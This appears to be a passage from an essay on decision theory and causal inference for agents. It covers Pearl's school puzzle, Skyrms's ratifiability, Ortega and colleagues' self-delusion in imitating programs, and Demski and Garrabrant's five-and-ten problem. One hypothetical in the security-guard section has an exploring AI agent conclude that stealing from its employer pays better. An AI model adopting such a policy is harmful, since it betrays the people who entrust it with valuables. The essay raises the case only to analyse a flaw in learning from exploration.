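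The trial can also be wrong in the other direction. Skyrms describes a Nice Demon who rewards an agent for doing what he predicted. If he predicted act 1, act 1 pays 1 and act 2 pays nothing. If he predicted act 2, act 2 pays 2 and act 1 pays nothing. Suppose he always predicts correctly where deliberation ends but can't predict a coin toss. In a trial among people who intended act 1, act 1 would pay 1 on average and act 2 would pay 0, which favours following the intention. Yet someone who leaned towards act 1 and then deliberately settled on act 2 would get 2, because the demon would have predicted the change. Both acts are ratifiable, so the ratifiability test doesn't rule out act 1 either.

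### Pearl's students and inevitable regret

Pearl published his puzzle about the two schools in 2013, with figures that make the regret as strong as possible. In the puzzle, researchers randomly assign 100 students to school A and 100 to school B, and half of each group fail the state exam. Another 200 students choose for themselves, 100 for each school, and all fail.

The algebra for two actions implies that students who were about to choose A would all have passed at B, and vice versa. Every student who reads the figures therefore seems bound to fail at whichever school he favours, and Pearl imagines one of them concluding that he might as well toss a coin.

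Students who use the data no longer resemble those in it, but Pearl also considers Joe, a student who ignores the data because he thinks he is special. If everyone in the study had the same attitude, Joe does resemble them, and he will fail. But he faces no dilemma, because he doesn't believe the data. Only a student who believes the data can face the dilemma, and his belief shows that he differs from the students in the study, so the data doesn't describe him.

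Skyrms's ratifiability lemma supports Pearl's point about belief. Suppose an agent knows that it will receive some information, revise its beliefs and choose the best act in light of them, and knows which act it would choose in each case. Skyrms proves that such an agent must already be certain of choosing an act that is ratifiable by its present beliefs. Learning that the agent will choose a particular act amounts to learning that it will receive one of the pieces of information that would lead it to choose that act. Since the act would be best after each of those pieces, it is also best given only that one of them arrives.

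Neither school is ratifiable on the students' figures, because switching would raise the chance of passing from 0 to 1. So nobody can apply those figures to his own final choice and also have the self-knowledge that Skyrms describes. Joe doesn't use the figures, so he avoids this conflict. A student who does use them avoids it by not applying them to his new choice.

Pearl says that if Joe is about to choose A and sees the data, he should switch to B. But if Joe has gone on to realise how futile his choices seem, Pearl says we don't know whether he should switch, because this realisation may have made him different from the students in the study.

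Given Pearl's own explanation of the figures, the second answer is more cautious than it needs to be. He suggests that school A neglects mathematics and school B neglects history, while the exam tests both. Students choose the school that teaches their stronger subject and never study their weaker one. If that is right, a student who is good at history and switches to the school that teaches mathematics will learn the mathematics he needs, however much he has thought about the choice. Pearl also remarks that nature here is neutral, unlike an opponent in a game, so the students are like the gambler rather than the traveller. His caution would be justified if the students failed because of something that reflection changes, such as how hard they work.

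### Can an agent predict its own choice?

Skyrms's updates begin with a probability that the traveller assigns to his own action. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that an agent can assign such a probability while deliberating.

Spohn questions what it could mean for an agent to assign probabilities to his own options. Decision theorists often measure a person's probability for an event by the bets he would accept. Suppose the gambler can buy a ticket for $90 that pays $100 if he plays M1. Unless playing another machine is worth over $10 more to him, he can buy the ticket, play M1 and make a sure $10 profit on the ticket. We can't infer from his willingness to buy it how likely he thought he was to play M1, because the ticket gives him a reason to play it. Spohn concludes that such probabilities have no place in a theory of decision.

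Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. If an agent is certain that it will choose rationally, and can work out which option is rational, it is already certain that it won't take any other. On Levi's view, an option that the agent is certain not to take is not open to it for the purposes of deliberation. The advice to choose the best option would then be empty, because no other option would be left.

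Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek have both replied to these arguments. The betting argument shows that offering a bet can disturb the probability it is meant to measure, much as questioning a gambler can change his choice, but it doesn't show that there was no probability before the bet was offered. Bets can disturb other beliefs too, and few people would conclude that those beliefs have no strength. The reply to Levi's argument is that being able to do something differs from being likely to do it. A person who always orders coffee can be almost sure of ordering it again while still being able to order tea and still weighing the two.

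The replies seem right about ordinary cases, where people predict themselves well enough to plan their day. Levi's argument has more force when the agent is certain of its own rationality, because that certainty can restrict what it can consistently believe about its choice. In Skyrms's Mean Demon case, a demon predicts the agent's act and, if the prediction is correct, imposes a loss of 50 for act 1 or 100 for act 2. No act is ratifiable, so an agent who knows that it will choose the best act, and also knows how it will break ties, can't have consistent beliefs about what it will do. If it doesn't know how it will break ties, the only consistent probabilities are 2/3 for act 1 and 1/3 for act 2. Both acts then have an expected loss of 33⅓, so the agent can't infer which act it will choose from knowing that it will choose an optimal one. If the agent will in fact choose the best act but doesn't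 know that it will, any probabilities are consistent.

Spohn and Levi's objection bears on Skyrms's model of deliberation much more than on the inspectors' trial. The inspectors assign probabilities to other people's choices, which neither philosopher forbids, and a coin toss gives each machine a probability of one half. A gambler who uses their results needs to notice where he is heading and find the matching row. He needs a probability for his own next choice only if he suspects that the casino has one.

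## Agents that know their own decision procedure

Noticing his inclination helps the gambler because he doesn't know what caused it. A computer program choosing between the machines might know its own code, which specifies everything that can affect its choice. If it can also look up the current value of each input, its intention may give it no further information.

Schulte and Poupart (2024) make this objection to the casino example in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*. They accept that people can be unaware of what causes their intentions. But a program's interface defines its possible inputs, and hence the causes of its outputs, so they think those causes are unlikely to be hidden from a learner with access to the program. Their argument concerns online learning, in which a learner learns from the results of its own actions. Such a learner observes whatever its actions were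 based on, including every common cause of those actions and their outcomes, so it can read the effect of an action directly from its own records.

### When the learner sees every input

To check the objection, we can divide the circumstances u into three parts. O contains the inputs to the program, all of which the learner observes. N contains random numbers that the program uses only for choosing. W contains everything else that affects the outcome. The equations are then

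I = f_X(O, N)

Y = f_Y(X, O, W).

Suppose that the random numbers are private, which means that once we know O, N carries no information about W. For a learner that has observed the inputs o and the intention *i*,

E[Y_x | O = o, I = i] = E[f_Y(x, o, W) | O = o, f_X(o, N) = i]

= E[f_Y(x, o, W) | O = o]

= E[Y_x | O = o].

The second step holds because, with o fixed, the intention depends only on N. So the intention adds no information about the outcome, even if the inputs affect both the choice and the outcome. Schulte and Poupart prove a version of this result for causal diagrams and extend it to sequences of decisions.

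In the casino, a program that knew the payout table and could read the sensors and the lights would already know its chance of winning on each machine. Learning which machine it was about to choose would not change either chance.

A language model is a real program of this kind. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) uses a structural causal model in which the preceding text, the language model and random noise determine each token. The language model gives every possible token a score, and the token with the highest sum of score and noise comes next. A learner with the text and the language model therefore has every input except the noise. Unless the same noise also affects the outcome, this learner gains no information from the choice of token about how the alternatives would turn out.

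A program can have the inputs to its decision procedure without understanding how it uses them. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports experiments in a simple grid world, where information that researchers could decode from a model did not necessarily govern what the model did. Editing the model's written reasoning strongly changed which actions it favoured, while editing an internal representation that predicted how decisive it would be had much less effect. A program that examined its own internal state could therefore misjudge what drives its choices. The proof is unaffected, because it requires the values of the inputs and no understanding of f_X. But the risk of misjudgement is a reason to record an intention by running the decision procedure instead of guessing its output from the internal state.

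The proof fails if the list of inputs is incomplete. Suppose a trading program searches for a good order until its time runs out, and a busy computer both shortens the search and delays the order. The computer's workload then affects both the intended order and the result, although it is not an input in the program's interface. This kind of exception is consistent with Schulte and Poupart's claim, which is only that hidden causes are unlikely for a program.

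The intention can also be useful when the learner has all the inputs but too little data. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have about a million possible combinations, far too many to estimate an average for each. Sorting the records by which of two actions the agent intended gives only two groups. The intention then summarises information the learner already has, although a different summary might work better.

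### Intentions that come from someone else

The objection is much weaker when the intention comes from a person or another system whose inputs the learner can't see. In Schulte and Poupart's own sports example, a player near the goal shoots if and only if he is healthy. His shot scores if and only if he is healthy and the goalkeeper is not. Each is healthy half the time, independently of the other. The player knows his own health, so he learns nothing from his intention to shoot. His coach can see where he is but not whether he is healthy, so the coach can learn about the player's health from that intention.

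| What the coach averages over, for players near the goal | Chance that a shot scores |
|---|---|
| Players who chose to shoot | 1/2 |
| Players told at random to shoot | 1/4 |
| Players who were about to do something else | 0 |

A player who isn't about to shoot must be unhealthy, so telling him to shoot is pointless. Suppose passing leads to a goal 10 per cent of the time, whatever the player's health. A coach who tells everyone near the goal to shoot gets a goal 25 per cent of the time. A coach who lets the players follow their intentions gets a goal from half of the healthy players' shots and a tenth of the unhealthy players' passes, which is 30 per cent overall. Unlike in the casino, the best policy here is to do what the player intends.

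Software that learns to drive from people's driving can be in the coach's position. In an example that Schulte and Poupart adapt from earlier work, drivers brake when they see the tail light of the car in front, but the software learns from drone footage that doesn't show tail lights, so it can't follow the same rule. If it shared control with a driver, it could detect that the driver was about to brake and treat this as evidence about the light.

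The objection therefore applies to a program that learns from its own actions and keeps all its inputs. It doesn't apply to software that advises or overrides people, such as the shop software that needed the manager's intentions, or to questions about the past. For example, if a healthy player near the goal passes and his team scores a moment later, the goalkeeper must be unhealthy, so a shot would certainly have scored. Before passing, the player could only have put a shot's chance of scoring at one half. Schulte and Poupart call such questions hindsight questions and show that they need a causal model even in online learning.

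### Why an agent's own action is an intervention

A learner that imitates someone with more information can also misinterpret its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a program builds a statistical model from records of the expert's choices.

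The program's model works well as long as the program only watches. Before the expert acts, the model gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

Now the program has to choose a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. It follows its model of the expert, which gives each box a probability of one half, and happens to pick box 1. If it then updates on "box 1 was chosen" as it did when the expert chose, it becomes certain that box 1 contains the prize. It would have become equally certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

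The remedy is to treat the choice as an intervention. Let θ be the box with the prize. Under do(box 1), the usual link from θ to the choice is cut, so the choice is no evidence about θ, and

P(prize | do(box 1)) = P(θ = 1) · 1 + P(θ = 2) · 0 = 1/2.

After opening the box, the program can learn from what it finds inside. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects."

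They also simulated a program that imitates an expert at a slot machine with several arms. The expert knows which arm is best but sometimes chooses another, and the program isn't told which is best. They show three runs of 20 rounds in which the program treated its past actions as evidence, and three in which it treated them as interventions. In the first set, it played the same wrong arm 19 times in one run and a different wrong arm 14 times in another, and settled on the best arm only in the third. In the second set, it was playing the best arm by the end of every run. These runs illustrate the argument more than they test it, but the errors are the kind it predicts.

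What an agent can learn from its choice before seeing any effects depends on what produced the choice. The gambler's inclination depends on the drink and the lights, so it is evidence about both. The program's pick came from a random number unrelated to the prize, so it is no evidence of where the prize is. This difference resolves the apparent conflict between the slogan and the gambler's method. If an assistant stopped the expert on the way to box 1 and opened box 2 instead, one could still infer from the expert's intention that the prize was in box 1, but could infer nothing from the assistant's action. An agent should therefore condition on its intention and intervene on the executed action, as the trial that records intentions does.

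If the program could see where the prize was, conditioning and intervening would give the same answer, because its choice could not add evidence about θ. Ortega and colleagues note that many practical tasks come close to this case, since the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that knows its own program may be able to work out what it will do before it does it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how this can spoil even a trivial decision. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it cares only about the money. If it is certain that it will take the $5, it can't calculate the expected result of taking the $10 by conditioning, because

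P(result | takes $10) = P(result and takes $10) / P(takes $10) = 0 / 0.

An agent that uses logical proof instead of probability has a worse problem. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the agent knows its own code and the code of its surroundings, which pay out the value of the note it takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it takes the $5, although we would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10.

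In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Let P be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0". The argument is as follows.

1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent's search then turns up a proof with x greater than y, so it takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, for the empty reason that its "if" part is false.
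3. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's own proof system can establish this.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
5. The agent therefore finds a proof and takes the $5.

Every statement in the argument is true, including "if I take $10, I get $0". The agent's mistake is to use this statement to judge what it would get by taking the $10. More thought doesn't help, because the agent's own choice makes the statement true. Demski and Garrabrant call such conditionals spurious counterfactuals.

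The agent could instead look for a proof that gives a value for each note, stop at the first one it finds, and take the note with the higher value. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, since the true values have a very short proof. But if the environment does the same thing through complicated code, a spurious proof can be shorter than the proof of the true values.

A structural causal model gives the right answer. In its outcome equation, taking $10 pays $10, and do($10) leaves that equation unchanged whatever the agent was going to do. But somebody first has to divide the world into an equation for the choice and an equation for the outcome. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, we see the problem from outside, with a gap where the agent goes, whereas the agent is part of the world it is reasoning about and can't simply observe how outcomes depend on its choice. The division is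 easy to find in this example, but much harder to find if the surroundings also contain copies or predictions of the agent.

### Taking the other action at random

No agent can be sure that its hardware will work, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that this slight uncertainty does not solve the problem. They describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and that damage would also harm it in other ways.

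Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10. Once in a million trips, a cosmic ray sends the agent right and causes damage that reduces the payoff by 100. If the agent conditions on going right, it expects 10 − 100 = −90, so it keeps going left. The probability of going right is no longer zero, and −90 is a correct average, but it is an average over damaged agents only. The cosmic ray is a common cause of the action and the outcome, like the drink in the casino.

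Epsilon-exploration makes the agent choose at random on a small share, ε, of occasions. If ε is 1 per cent, the agent takes the right path on about 0.5 per cent of its trips for reasons unconnected with its circuits. These trips far outnumber the ones caused by cosmic rays, so the average for going right becomes about 9.98 and the agent learns to go right. Exploration also helps in the five-and-ten problem, because an agent that sometimes takes the $10 finds that it gets $10, so "if I take $10, I get $0" is false on those occasions.

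Random exploration works only if the agent can't tell in advance when it will explore. If it can, it may treat the random rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about the other rounds, where the untaken action still has probability zero. A program that could read the seed of its random number generator would have this problem. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule under which an agent that becomes too sure of its next action takes a different one.

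Exploration can also lead an agent to choose a worse action, which better choices in later rounds can make up for. An agent that chooses only once between $5 and $10 has no later rounds, so choosing at random just risks getting the $5.

### Exploring without losing the intention

Epsilon-exploration and the inspectors' trial both give the untaken action a positive probability, but exploration alone doesn't preserve the intention. Suppose that software at the casino carries out a gambler's choice nine times in ten and otherwise picks a machine at random. If its log contains only the machine and the result, both machines show a win rate of

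0.95(0.15) + 0.05(0.45) = 0.165,

because 95 per cent of the people playing each machine had intended to play it. If the log also marks the random rounds, the software can look at those alone, but both machines then pay 30 per cent, as in the inspectors' original test. Only a log that includes the intended machine reveals the difference between 0.15 and 0.45.

With that extra column, the software is running the inspectors' improved trial with a heavily weighted coin, so it learns more slowly. It needs about 4,000 rounds to collect 100 records of people who intended M1 but played M2, compared with 400 if it tossed a fair coin every time.

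Many exploring programs first decide whether to explore, and work out their preferred action only if they decide not to. They therefore have no intention to record on a random round. Bareinboim and colleagues similarly remark that ordinary randomisation bypasses the agent's whole deliberation. To record an intention every round, these programs would have to work out their preferred action before drawing the random number.

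Separating the intention from the executed action also makes some self-knowledge harmless. An agent may be able to prove that it intends to take the $5, but it can't prove that it will take the $5 if a random draw it can't foresee determines which note it takes. The average result for "intended $5, took $10" is then well defined, and in the five-and-ten problem it is $10.

Like the gambler, a program can notice its intention and reverse it, but it cannot correctly predict its final action and then do the opposite. Demski and Garrabrant make this point about an outside predictor who announces a forecast to an agent determined to defy it.

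Once the agent stops randomising and follows the best rule, it may again be able to prove what it will do. Conditioning on the other action then gives 0/0, as before, so the agent has to rely on the averages from the trial. That is reasonable only if each action has the same effect whether the agent chooses it deliberately or at random.

### When random and deliberate actions have different effects

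Demski and Garrabrant's example of a security guard violates this condition. An agent that explores at random applies for a job guarding valuables, and the interviewer can read its code. Suppose the job pays 10 a day and a theft brings in another 5. The interviewer doesn't mind a very rare random theft but won't hire an agent that steals on purpose. On days when the agent steals at random, it gets 15 instead of 10, so it concludes that stealing is better. If it adopts stealing as its normal policy, it doesn't get the job and earns nothing.

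Recording the intention wouldn't help, because the record for "intended to be honest, stole" would contain the same 15, for the same reason the trial in Damascus misled the traveller. To get the right comparison, the agent would need to randomise its policy before the interview. It would then find that honesty yields 10 and deliberate theft yields 0.

Updateless decision theory recommends the policy the agent's earlier self would have committed to, which here is to be honest. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that this makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation, and a realistic agent keeps encountering possibilities it hadn't thought of.

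The difficulty also arises when the other party is a copy of the agent. Suppose that two identical programs each choose whether to cooperate. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If an experimenter records what one program intends and randomises only that program's action, these are the results:

| Intention of both programs | Payoff if the coin picks "cooperate" | Payoff if the coin picks "defect" |
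|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 5 |
| Defect | 0 | 1 |

Two programs that always defect get 1 each, while two that always cooperate get 3 each, even though defecting looks better in both rows.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) accept that such an agent should treat its own choice as evidence. Each of their agents predicts both its own actions and its observations, using a single model of a "universe" that includes the agent. It expects its copy to choose as it does, so it compares 3 (both cooperate) with 1 (both defect) and cooperates. This is evidential decision theory, and a causal decision theorist would still object that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does. The two sides can agree on all four payoffs and still disagree about whether the agent is choosing one program's action or, in effect, both.

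An agent can condition on its own action without deluding itself about the boxes, although this seems to contradict Ortega and colleagues' advice. Their program went wrong because it applied a model of a well-informed expert to its own uninformed guess. An accurate model of the program would show that its guesses are unrelated to the prize, so conditioning on the guess would also give one half. The twins' choices, however, are related because the same code produces both.

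Demski and Garrabrant leave open how much an agent's choice should count as evidence about a program only roughly similar to its own. Meulemans and colleagues measure the similarity by how much shorter a joint description of the two programs is than separate descriptions. They prove that their agents approach a stable pattern in which each one acts as well as it can given its own beliefs, provided it initially gave the true universe some probability. But an agent corrects its beliefs mainly by seeing the results of the actions it takes, so one that never takes the $10 could keep expecting to gain nothing by taking it.
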